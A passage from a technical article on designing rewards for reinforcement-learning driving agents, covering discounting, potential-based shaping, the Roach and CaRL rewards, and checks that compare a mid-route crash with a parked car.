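With d in metres, the second formula gives no reward when the car is one metre off centre. Further out, the reward is negative and proportional to speed, so slowing down raises it. If d were a fraction of the road's width, the penalty for the same distance would be much smaller. The variant with a free margin gives the same reward across the full width of the road. It did worst of the three formulas with a distance term, and Jaritz and colleagues suggest that its flat part is less suited to gradient-based learning.

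The CARLA formula subtracts points when the car moves onto the pavement but not while it stays there, and gives them back when the car returns to the road. Without discounting, a shortcut across the pavement therefore loses no points overall. The points for progress add up to the starting distance on any route, but a shortcut earns them sooner, which is an advantage if the agent discounts future rewards. In the hardest task in the training town, the trained agent drove onto the pavement about once every 0.75 km, compared with once every 13 km for an agent trained by imitation. This doesn't prove that the reward was at fault, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead point to the difficulty of tuning the algorithm, the difficulty of the task and the lack of data augmentation.

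The collision term is harder to judge because the formula doesn't give the unit of damage. Knox and colleagues assume a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the penalty for wrecking the car equals the penalty for losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe a large negative reward for hitting pedestrians, so their unit was presumably much smaller.

### What the centre line costs

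Toromanoff and colleagues started without the heading term, and their cars weaved because the distance term penalises small swings only lightly. A car that swings 0.2 metres to either side of the centre line never loses more than 0.05 per step from the distance term, whereas it loses 0.25 for a heading error of 5°. When they removed the heading term from the finished system, the average angle between car and road rose from about 0.85° to 1.39°, and the share of intersections that the car crossed successfully fell from about 75% to 65%. The way the agent steered also contributed to weaving. Even with the heading term, an agent that chose changes in the steering angle, instead of the angle itself, had an average heading error of 1.64°.

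A reward term for staying near the centre line can also prevent good driving. Jaritz and colleagues note that their cars did not take the best racing line, which cuts the inside of a bend. They attribute this to the network's lack of anticipation and to the car always trying to stay in the centre of the track.

The reward v(cos α − d) discourages a car from taking the racing line through a bend. For example, a car 2 metres wide on a road 8 metres wide can move 3 metres to either side of the centre line. In a right-angled bend with a centre-line radius of 50 metres, it can enter from the outside, touch the inside at the middle of the bend and leave on the outside, following a path with a radius of about 67 metres. The speed that the tyres can hold grows with the square root of the radius, so the car can corner about 16% faster than on the centre line. But at the inside of the bend, the reward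 is v(1 − 3) = −2v if d is in metres, and a 16% gain in speed cannot make up for that. The variant with a free margin would allow the racing line without a penalty.

A family car in a city should usually stay near the centre of the lane. Even there, the term rewards the car for holding that position when it should move over for a cyclist or a badly parked van.

### Signs and endings

Suppose the designer of the toy task wants the car to hurry, and subtracts 1 point per step instead of adding 1. The destination is 50 steps away, the penalty for leaving the road is still 10, and there is no discount. A perfect drive scores −50. Leaving the road at once scores −10, and leaving remains the better choice until only ten steps are left. The designer can make the perfect drive score higher by raising the penalty for leaving the road above 50, or by adding a bonus above 40 for arriving.

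Published rewards can have the same problem. Knox and colleagues describe a reward for driving through a simulated roundabout that subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision. A car that stands still until the 50-second time limit loses 50 points, five times the penalty for a collision. The reward also adds points for speed, so a competent driver scores far higher, but an agent that has not yet learned to drive may find that it loses fewer points by crashing.

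A positive reward per step has the opposite fault. If arriving ends the episode, the rewards stop, so the car can do best by waiting just short of its destination. To prevent this, the bonus for arriving must be larger than the value of waiting forever, which at +1 per step is 10 with γ = 0.9 and 100 with γ = 0.99.

Termination has this effect because the learning update gives a finished drive no future value. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019) uses the reward alone as the target after a collision, so ending an episode removes any future reward the agent expected. A car that earns 0.75 per step under the reward of Toromanoff and colleagues, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, expects about 75 more points. The penalty of −1 for a collision adds little to that loss. If the agent expects to lose points in the future, the same rule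 makes a crash attractive.

Toromanoff and colleagues end an episode when the car strays more than 2 metres from the lane's centre, hits something, runs a red light or stands still for no reason. The last rule discourages the agent from staying parked. Eleven of the studies that Delavari and colleagues review have a similar rule, typically ending the episode after 30 to 60 seconds without movement. Toromanoff and colleagues also train the agent without a destination. The route continues until the car makes a mistake, so the agent has no reason to put off arriving.

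In an experiment on braking, they fixed the desired speed at 40 km/h, so that only termination could teach the car to stop. The car then passed 31% of traffic lights without an infraction and 42% of pedestrians without a collision, compared with about 98% and 82–85% under the full reward. They conclude that the speed term is important for learning to brake.

The arithmetic suggests another reason. With a fixed desired speed, a stationary car earns nothing from the speed term. If it has stopped 0.2 metres off centre and 1° askew, it loses 0.1 per step. Over a 30-second red light, the discounted loss is about 9.5, and the driving that follows adds back less than 5. The penalty for running the light is 1, so if the red light is long enough, the best policy under that reward is to run it. Under the full reward, the desired speed at a red light is 0, so the waiting car earns 0.9 per step.

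An episode can also end before anything has gone wrong, for example when the car comes too close to another vehicle. According to Aradi, this speeds up training because the agent gets the failure signal sooner, but it needs careful design. An agent that never experiences a narrow gap can't learn how to get out of one. Nageshrao and colleagues instead used a set of simple traffic rules to check each action and replace unsafe ones. The algorithm records each rejected action as if it had caused a collision, so the agent learns from the penalty while the drive continues.

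### How far ahead the agent looks

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the weights on all future steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the same total as counting the next 100 steps in full and ignoring the rest. At ten steps a second, this gives the agent a horizon of about ten seconds. The weights shrink gradually, so a reward ten seconds away still has 37% of its full weight, but one a minute away has only 0.2%.

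The same γ gives a different horizon when the steps have a different length. These settings come from the details that Knox and colleagues collected:

| Task | Length of a step | γ | Approximate horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving (the CIRL agent) | 0.1 s | 0.9 | 1 s |
| Rally game (Jaritz and colleagues) | 0.033 s | 0.99 | 3.3 s |
| City driving (Toromanoff and colleagues) | 0.1 s | 0.99 | 10 s |
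| Roundabout | 0.4 s | 0.99 | 40 s |
| Lane changes | 2 s | 0.99 | 200 s |

A car at 60 km/h needs nearly three seconds of firm braking to stop, which is longer than the first horizon in the table. A designer who changes the length of a step should also change γ to keep the same horizon. A ten-second horizon requires γ = 0.99 with 0.1-second steps, but γ = 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, with 0.4-second steps.

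Discounting also weakens a reward for arriving. If the destination is ten minutes away, at ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, that reward counts at the start of the drive for less than 10⁻²⁶ of its full value, so the agent has to rely on rewards along the way. Knox and colleagues note that a task with a definite end, such as a drive, is generally thought to need no discount, and that researchers use one because it helps deep networks learn. The agent then optimises a somewhat different task from the one people care about.

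Readers can therefore learn little from a reward formula unless the designer also states the step length, the discount factor and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely gave all of these in full.

### What a full driving reward would have to cover

Staying on the road is a small part of driving. The review by Delavari and colleagues, published in 2025, lists which of its roughly 100 CARLA studies use each kind of reward term. Counting the studies gives a picture of common practice:

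| What the term rewards or penalises | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Collisions | 72 |
| Speed, compared with a target | 59 |
| Distance from the lane's centre or the planned path | 38 |
| Heading | 31 |
| Reaching the goal | 26 |
| Large or abrupt steering | 21 |
| Progress towards the goal | 14 |
| Breaking traffic rules | 7 |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 4 |

Far more designers reward speed than progress. A speed reward can still rule out circling if it is combined with terms for lane position and heading. Designers give much less attention to the law and passengers' comfort. The counts don't show how heavily each study weights its terms, and a simulator without traffic lights needs no penalty for running them.

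Each item, even progress, is harder to measure than its name suggests. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. A reward proportional to distance scores them equally, although most passengers would prefer a cancelled ride to being left halfway. How much a partial trip is worth also depends on the errand, since a passenger going to a chemist's may want urgent medicine or a snack.

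The designer has to decide how much the penalty for a collision should depend on its severity. One reward that Knox and colleagues describe subtracts 1000(v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, so the penalty is 1,500 for a crash at 1 m/s and 100,500 for one at 10 m/s. The CIRL agent's reward subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, whatever the speed. It also adds as much as the car's speed in km/h at every step. At 60 km/h, the car can offset the penalty for hitting a pedestrian in two steps, or a fifth of a second, ignoring the reward it loses when the episode ends.

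Legal penalties include fines, lost time and prison, which have no common unit. They also leave out harm to other people and differ between regions.

Designers usually measure comfort by acceleration and jerk. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a penalty proportional to the steering angle times the square of the speed, so the same steering angle is penalized four times as much at twice the speed. Such terms miss some of what passengers feel. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than the passenger would. Even if the car was never in danger, the passenger is frightened before the braking starts, when there is nothing unusual to measure. Asking passengers to rate each ride would be intrusive and subject to bias. Whether they use the service again might be a better measure, but it is known far too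 late to evaluate individual steering decisions.

The designer has to combine the measurements into a single number. Most designers use a weighted sum, in which the weights determine how much of one term makes up for another. In the CARLA formula, moving the whole car onto the pavement lowers the reward as much as losing two metres of progress. A weighted sum also has trouble expressing conditions. If success means arriving without a collision, no amount of progress should make up for a crash, but in a weighted sum enough progress always does.

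Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the common unit. Some prices already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a manoeuvre that adds a one-in-a-billion risk of death would cost about 1.2 cents. Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a driving agent on such a reward. Designers would still need to put a price on frightening a passenger or making a street harder for residents to cross. They would also have to decide how to weigh the interests of passengers, manufacturers, regulators, other road users and residents against each other. Adding up everyone's gains and losses in dollars counts a dollar lost by a pedestrian the same as a dollar gained by a taxi firm, and a regulator might well reject that weighting.

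## Extra rewards that help learning, and when they change the task

An untrained car can learn nothing from a reward even when every weight in it is right. Suppose the toy car's only reward is +1 for reaching a destination 50 steps down the road. A car that steers at random stays on the road long enough to get there in about one drive in 43,000. Every other drive has a return of 0, so Q-learning has no errors to correct and PPO has no evidence that any action is better than another. If the destination were 100 steps away, the car would reach it about once in two billion drives.

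Designers therefore add hints, which are smaller rewards for things a good driver does along the way, such as getting closer to the destination. This is called *reward shaping*. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces the idea to B. F. Skinner's work on conditioning in the 1930s. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the reward that measures success and F is the hint. The designer still judges the trained policy by R alone, and the best policy for R + F may be a bad one for R.

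### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), an on-policy relative of Q-learning. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

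This is the circling loophole from the previous section. If the goal is far away, each lap earns the reward for getting about one circle's diameter closer, or 40 to 100 metres. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

### Hints that cancel out

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of hint that an agent can't collect by going in circles. The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ (phi), a function that gives every state a number. For a car, Φ could be minus the distance to the destination in metres. The hint for moving from state s to state s′ is then

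F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a car drives a 20-metre loop, ten metres towards the destination and ten back, with γ = 1. A bonus of 1 for each metre gained, with no penalty for metres lost, gives the car +10 per lap. The potential-based hint gives +10 on the way out and −10 on the way back, for a total of 0.

With discounting, the hints cancel in the same way. Write Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ for the potentials of four successive states. The discounted hints for the three steps between them are

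(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each potential in the middle of the sum appears twice, with equal weight and opposite signs, so the two cancel. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀. If γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term approaches zero as the drive goes on. That leaves −Φ₀, which depends only on where the car started. The hints change every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

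The same reasoning works from any later state. The value of action a in state s changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the actions keep the same order. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, Klassen (2016) points out that this holds for every policy, not only the best one. A policy that is close to the best with the hints is therefore just as close without them.

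The table compares discounted returns (γ = 0.99) under three kinds of hint for a car 40 metres from its destination. The car moves one metre per step, and arriving earns 10 points and ends the episode.

| Behaviour | No hint | +1 per metre gained | Metres gained minus metres lost | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the destination | 6.8 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 46.8 |
| Repeat the 20-metre loop forever | 0 | 52.5 | 5.0 | 40.0 |
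| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40.0 |

The one-sided bonus makes looping the best policy. The potential-based hint adds exactly 40 points to every row, so the differences between policies stay the same. This requires giving even the parked car 0.4 points per step. Since the hint adds as much for parking as for driving, only R can make driving score higher than staying parked.

The hint in the fourth column subtracts lost metres but leaves out γ. It gets the order right here, but it equals the potential-based hint minus an extra 1% of the remaining distance at every step, so it favours routes that get close to the destination early. A designer may well want to favour those routes in the main reward, as with the progress rewards in the previous section, but doing so through a hint changes the task.

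If the potential-based hint changes no comparison between policies, it may seem odd that it helps at all. It helps because the agent gets the information earlier. Give the toy car from the first section a potential of 10 on the road and 0 off it. Each step on the road now pays 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. The Q-learning table starts at 0, so its seven safe entries are correct before the first drive. Without the hint, the entry for going straight from the centre had only reached 9.23 of its final 10 after 50 updates. The agent still has to learn the two entries for leaving the road, which settle at −20. (Starting all the entries at 10 and giving no hints would work just as well.)

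The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because then every state has a value of 0 under that policy and the agent has very little left to learn. A designer who knew those values would have little need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is a guess. Ng and colleagues tested such guesses on a grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner and lost 1 point per step. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They roughly estimated the points the agent would still lose as its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. In a second task, the agent had to collect flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. They reported that potentials of this kind can shorten learning substantially.

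### What the guarantee requires

The potential must depend only on the state and stay fixed during training, and the hint must use the same γ as the agent's return. With γ = 1, the theorem also needs an end state with potential 0 that the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing more. Every policy must eventually reach that state. A car that can circle forever breaks this condition unless the designer adds a time limit.

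The potential at the end also matters with discounting, if episodes can end. Suppose γ = 1 and Φ is the number of metres covered so far. A car crashes after 30 metres, and the designer leaves the potential at 30. The crashed car ends with 30 points from hints, while a car parked until the time limit gets none, so the hints make crashing better than waiting. If the potential is 0 at every ending, the crash step subtracts the 30 points.

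Taking the points back also removes any credit for a drive that nearly succeeded, and some designers want to keep that credit. *Tev* (2026), a system that trains AI agents on long computer tasks, rewards progress as a difference of potentials but deliberately gives up the guarantee, so that a half-finished task scores higher than an untouched one. Every successful attempt still scores higher than every failed one.

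Ng and colleagues also proved that any hint without the potential-based form can make a worse policy the best one in some task, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the task. For example, a bonus that the agent can collect only once can't build up over repeated laps, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, notes that it can still change which behaviour scores best. If a car gets 5 points for passing a checkpoint on the main road, it won't take a quicker side street unless the side street saves more than 5 points.

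Many designers want hints that change as the agent improves. Bahrpeyma reports that researchers have extended the theorem to potentials that vary over time, but finds little guidance on how changing hints interact with neural networks and replay buffers. One difficulty is that hints from an old potential, if they are included in the stored rewards, no longer cancel against the new ones. Knox and colleagues suggest a temporary hint for driving. The designer chooses a collision penalty strict enough for real roads, but starts training with a much smaller one so that the agent doesn't learn to stay still. The designer then raises the penalty to the full amount as the driving improves, so the agent finishes training on the true reward.

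The guarantee has had limited influence on practice. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler hints that lack the guarantee. Before that study, researchers had mostly tested potential-based hints on grids and other small problems.

### Hints in published driving rewards

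Driving research follows the same pattern. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents and judged that 13 of them shaped their rewards and two more arguably did. Eight of those 13 were among the ten papers they examined in detail. None of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints preserved the best policy. Only two, by Jaritz and colleagues and by Toromanoff and colleagues, acknowledged using shaping. The classification involves some judgement, because when a paper never states its true reward, the reader has to decide which terms are hints.

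The reward functions in the papers gave cars extra reward for passing other vehicles, keeping further away from them, not changing lanes and steering straight at all times. Each of these behaviours usually goes with good driving, but it is easy to think of situations where it doesn't. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

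True goals can also conflict, as when a passenger wants a ride that is both cheap and quick. Knox and colleagues argue that using more fuel to save time can make the drive better overall, if the weights are right. But an agent that gives up safety or time to collect more of a hint makes the drive worse, and this can go unnoticed if the hint speeds up learning.

The standard textbook advice is to reward the outcome one wants, not the method one expects the agent to use. Knowledge about how to drive can instead go into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates, as with the toy car's value table, which started at 10.

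### Waiting for the next red light

The PPO driving agent Roach was trained with detailed hints that both helped it learn and changed how it drove. Its reward, like that of Toromanoff and colleagues, adds up terms for speed, position and heading, and hand-written rules calculate the desired value of each at every step. The desired speed is at most 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h) and falls when the rules detect an obstacle. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021), which introduced Roach, reports that the speed term helped training substantially. It also reports that on multi-lane roads the car slowed down for vehicles in neighbouring lanes, because the rules had counted those vehicles as obstacles during training.

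Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. At a red light the desired speed is 0, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward at every step with no risk of a collision. When the light turns green, it gets little or no speed reward if it stays still. But lights in the CARLA simulator are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so the car soon gets the full reward again.

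Waiting at the light can have a higher value than driving. Suppose the light is green for 5 seconds and red for 30, and a waiting car earns 0 per step on green and 1 on red, at ten steps a second with γ = 0.99. At the moment the light turns green, waiting forever has a value of about 59. A beginner that drives on might earn 0.9 per step but crash once every ten seconds on average, which ends the episode with −1, so driving has a value of only 44. Waiting is better until the car can drive for about 20 seconds between crashes. Driving would have a value of 90 for a car that never crashed, but an agent that always waits doesn't get the practice it needs to drive that well.

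Waiting is then a *local optimum*, a policy that any small change makes worse even though a very different policy would score higher. Many of the training runs escaped it, but the cars still slowed down when approaching green lights. Jaeger and colleagues presume that the cars did this to arrive during the next red. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before the light and accelerated to 5 after passing it.

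The rules also cause trouble when the car changes lanes. A route planner decides in advance where the car should change lanes, and the episode ends if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the planned lane. If another vehicle is in the way where the car should change lanes, the car has to stop and wait, even on a highway. Often it changed lanes anyway and hit the other vehicle.

### A reward for completing the route

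Jaeger and colleagues replaced this sum with a reward whose only source of points is progress along the route. They call the resulting agent CaRL. Its reward at step t is

r_t = RC_t × (product of all p_t) − T

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes during that step. Each p_t is a soft penalty, a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the points for progress while the car breaks a rule:

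| Rule | Factor when the car breaks it |
|---|---|
| Stay off the pavement and the oncoming lanes | 0 |
| Keep to the centre of the lane (outside junctions) | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
| Keep to the speed limit | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Stay at least one second from a predicted collision | 0.5 |
| Drive comfortably, by six measures of acceleration, jerk and turning | 1 minus one-twelfth for each measure exceeded |

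The episode ends if the car collides, leaves the road, runs a red light or a stop sign, strays more than 30 metres from the route, or stands still for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 if the car collides or runs a red light, and 0 otherwise.

On a one-kilometre route, a car at 36 km/h covers a metre in a tenth of a second and earns 0.1 points. If it is 4 km/h over the limit and exceeds two of the comfort measures, it earns 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.83, or about 0.04. Because the soft penalties are multipliers, they can reduce the points for moving but can't make them negative. A beginner that drives badly for 20 metres and then crashes earns up to 2 − 1 = 1 point, while a parked car earns 0. So a beginner can earn more by setting off than by staying parked, which may not be true under a reward that subtracts points for every fault.

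Jaeger and colleagues give three principles for this design:

1. The total reward is finite. A route contains 100 points, so a car cannot gain more by waiting at lights or driving in circles.
2. The reward specifies what to do, not how to do it, and uses no rule-based planner.
3. The best policy for the reward is also the best policy for the driving score.

The design doesn't follow the second principle completely, because the factor for the centre of the lane is a hint about how to drive. Jaeger and colleagues included it because without it the agent learned to drive but ignored the lanes, which looked unnatural. For nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, they applied no penalty within half a metre of the centre because a car sometimes has to move over for parked vehicles.

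The third principle leaves out the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the expected reward from the rest of a long route is only about 10 points in the example, so a crash halfway loses the car about 11 points instead of the 51 it would lose without discounting. But the discount is also the only incentive to drive faster, because the reward has no term for time.

The agent can also get hints from what it observes. CaRL's input at first included a drawing of the planned route, lane by lane. Even when the reward left the car free to choose its lane, it mostly followed the drawing and crashed at the same planned lane changes. Jaeger and colleagues then drew the route only inside junctions, which reduced those collisions, but the car sometimes took the wrong turn.

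### How the comparison depends on the amount of data

PPO makes each update from a portion of its recent experience, called a *mini-batch*. Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards with mini-batches of 256 and 1,024 steps, averaging five training runs for each combination. They collected about ten million steps of driving in every run. The driving scores, out of 100, were:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
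|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum of many terms) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 | 38 |

With small mini-batches, the detailed hints led to a score 13 points higher. With larger ones, the Roach agent got stuck standing still on many routes, where it collected the rewards for position and heading but missed most of the speed reward. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps makes the updates smoother, so the agent is less likely to leave a local optimum by chance. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

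Each at its better setting, the two rewards did about equally well, scoring 38 and 34, with standard deviations of 3 and 7 points between training runs. The stronger argument for the simple reward is that it works with large mini-batches, which let many simulators run in parallel and so make it practical to train on much more data. With 300 million steps and mini-batches of 16,384, CaRL's score rose to 64. The starting score was 31 rather than 38 because the researchers had by then widened the car's view and removed most of the drawn route, which made the task harder to learn from little data. The large run took a week on one machine with eight graphics processors.

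The original Roach settings scored 22 on the same test, but the 42-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone, because CaRL also had 30 times as much data, a wider view and better training settings. No run in the study used the Roach reward for 300 million steps. Training with that reward had already failed with mini-batches of 1,024, so it probably would not have benefited from the same scaling, though a different algorithm might have changed that. The success of the simple reward may also depend on the algorithm. PPO as used here relies heavily on the rewards that actually follow an action, and Jaeger and colleagues note that learning from a reward with so few hints might be harder with methods based on Q-learning.

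PDM-Lite, a planner that follows hand-written rules and involves no learning, still did better than CaRL. It scored 73 and completed every route, while CaRL completed 82% of the distance. However, PDM-Lite uses information that no real car would have. It reads from the simulator which hazard is coming and how the designers have set it up, and it has special rules for some hazards. Writing such rules was feasible because the test contained only seven types of hazard. PDM-Lite was also slower, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4. An agent trained to imitate PDM-Lite without the extra information scored 62, about the same as CaRL.

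On nuPlan, adding terms together worked better than multiplying penalties. Jaeger and colleagues trained a second version of CaRL with a reward that added up progress, safe distances, speed and comfort in the same proportions as nuPlan's own score. In traffic that reacts to the car, it scored 93.1, compared with 90.6 for the version with multiplied penalties and 92.1 for the best rule-based planner. The second version also had twice as much training data, so the reward may not account for the whole gain. In preliminary experiments in CARLA, the same kind of reward made the driving worse, because a car could stand still and collect the points for speed, comfort and safe distances. In nuPlan, each scene starts with the car already moving at the speed of the human driver in the recording, and a car that stops may be hit from behind by recorded traffic that doesn't react to it. The agent therefore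 gets experience of driving even if it would earn no more reward by setting off than by standing still.

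## Checking a reward on paper before training

Jaeger and colleagues trained cars on Roach's reward and found that it encourages waiting at green lights. A designer can find many faults like this before training, with very little effort, by calculating the return for a few imagined drives. Knox and colleagues developed eight such checks, most of which can be done by hand with only a formula, and applied them to published driving research. The final version of their survey appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

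Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every paper they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, and added some from venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for closer study and wrote to the authors for missing details. Those ten date from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe older reward designs.

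| Check | What to ask | What to do about a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward contain hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged? | Write the true reward and the hints separately, and use a safe kind of hint or none |
| 2. Ordering | When people agree that one drive is better than another, does it have the higher return? | Change the reward until it does |
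| 3. Risk | How often can a car crash before driving becomes no better than staying parked? | Adjust the reward to a level of risk that people accept |
| 4. Loopholes | Does some bad behaviour raise the return? | Stop rewarding it |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Does the reward leave out something people care about? | Add it |
| 6. Overlaps | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Remove the overlap |
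| 7. Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward to make the agent perform better? | Change the reward only to measure outcomes better, and tune any hints separately |
| 8. Incomplete description | Are the formula, the termination rule, the discount factor or the step length missing? | Write them all down, with reasons |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Failing any of the last four is a warning that the designer should look more closely.

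### A crash against a parked car

People find it hard to give a drive a consistent score, but they can often tell which of two drives is better. For the ordering check, Knox and colleagues chose a pair that nearly everyone would rank the same way. In one drive, the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it never leaves its parking space. The parked car is useless but harmless, so it should have the higher return.

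Under the original CARLA reward, a metre of progress is worth 1 point. Take a route of 1 km, and suppose the car reaches 60 km/h, swerves completely into the opposite lane and crashes after 500 metres. With the terms for speed, damage and the opposite lane, its return is

500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 × 1 − 2 = 501

The parked car gets 0, so the crash scores about 500 points higher. This calculation uses the survey's damage scale, which runs from 0 to 1. On a finer scale, a crash would have to register more than 25 million units of damage for the parked car to score higher.

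Knox and colleagues could do the same calculation for nine of the ten rewards; in the tenth task, a collision appears to be impossible. The table also includes the return for a successful drive.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection with a blocked view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
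| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway with overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Rally game (Jaritz and colleagues) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Only the first two rewards put the crash below the parked car. In the other seven, the crash scores higher. (The survey's appendix gives −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but that figure leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The survey's later results fit −2,342.)

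The seven rewards that fail all give the car points at every step for moving, for matching a target speed or for keeping its distance from other vehicles. Over hundreds of steps, these points add up to far more than a single penalty for crashing. The two rewards that pass give no points along the way, and they subtract a little for each step and a lot for a collision.

These numbers depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths. Knox and colleagues also assumed that the car drives nearly perfectly until it crashes, which raises the return of the crash. However, the margins are so wide that halving the points for driving would not change the order in any of the seven cases. Discounting doesn't change the order for the CARLA reward either, since the crash still has a return of about 160 with γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second. The rally game is a special case because the safety standards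 of real roads shouldn't apply to a racing game.

A reward that scores parking above a crash can still be useless. The toy car's first reward does this, but even a perfect driver only ties with the parked car. The designer should also check that success scores above parking.

### How many crashes the reward allows

The ordering check gives a yes or a no. To measure how much risk a reward allows, Knox and colleagues use an idea from utility theory. Suppose a car succeeds on a fraction p of its trips and crashes halfway on the rest. If p is close to 1, driving should be better than staying parked, and if p is close to 0, it should be worse. Somewhere in between is an *indifference point*, where the two are equally good:

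G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return of each drive. Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

In the survey's worked example, a crash has a return of −10, parking −5 and success 10. Driving and parking are therefore equally good when the probability of success is p = 5/20 = 0.25, or one success for every three crashes. At that rate, the car completes a third of a successful trip per collision, plus half of the trip that ends in the crash, for a total of 0.83 trips. If a trip is 1 km long, driving has a higher expected return than parking as long as the car covers more than 0.83 km per collision.

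For the intersection reward in the table, p is 0.83 and the distance is 0.11 km. For LeTS-Drive, p is 0.96 and the test routes are only about 40 metres long, which gives 1.02 km per collision, the strictest of the nine. The seven rewards that failed the ordering check have no indifference point, because under them a car that crashes halfway through every trip still scores higher than a parked one.

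Knox and colleagues compared these distances with crash rates for human drivers in the United States. They took the rate for 16- and 17-year-olds, the age group with the most crashes per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drivers of that age who are over the legal alcohol limit. Those drivers are not allowed on the road, so a reward should surely favour driving only for a car that crashes less often than they do. None of the nine rewards meets this standard. The drunk teenagers crash roughly once every 2,000 km, and even the strictest reward would favour driving for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often.

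The comparison is rough because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police, on ordinary roads, while LeTS-Drive steers through crowds at about 5 km/h. These differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000. An indifference point doesn't predict how often the trained car will crash, because an agent that can avoid collisions earns more by doing so under almost any of these rewards. It matters when safe driving isn't possible, for example in a snowstorm, and the car has to choose between a risky drive and staying where it is.

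There is a shortcut for rewards that give a parked car nothing. Suppose that driving earns r points per kilometre and a collision costs C points. A car that covers d kilometres between collisions earns r × d and then loses C, so driving is better than parking when

d > C / r

In the CARLA example, C is about 2 and r is 1,000, so the threshold is about 2 metres, ignoring the few points for gaining speed. To raise the threshold to the drunk teenagers' 2,000 km, the designer would have to increase the collision penalty to 2 million points.

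Regulators also use distances of this kind. California requires companies to report each collision and how far their test cars drive per *disengagement*, which is when the safety driver takes over or the autonomous mode switches off. Knox and colleagues point out that these measures don't account for how difficult the roads were or, except for distance per death, how serious the outcome was. It helps to look at both disengagements and collisions, because a cautious safety driver who takes over often will reduce the distance per disengagement while increasing the distance per collision.

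### Two newer rewards

The survey did not include either of the following rewards. The checks on them are new calculations that neither paper reports, and they leave out discounting, as Knox and colleagues do.

The CaRL reward of Jaeger and colleagues gives 100 points for a complete route and subtracts 1 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway, with no minor faults before the crash, has a return of 50 − 1 = 49. A parked car gets 0, and a successful drive gets 100.

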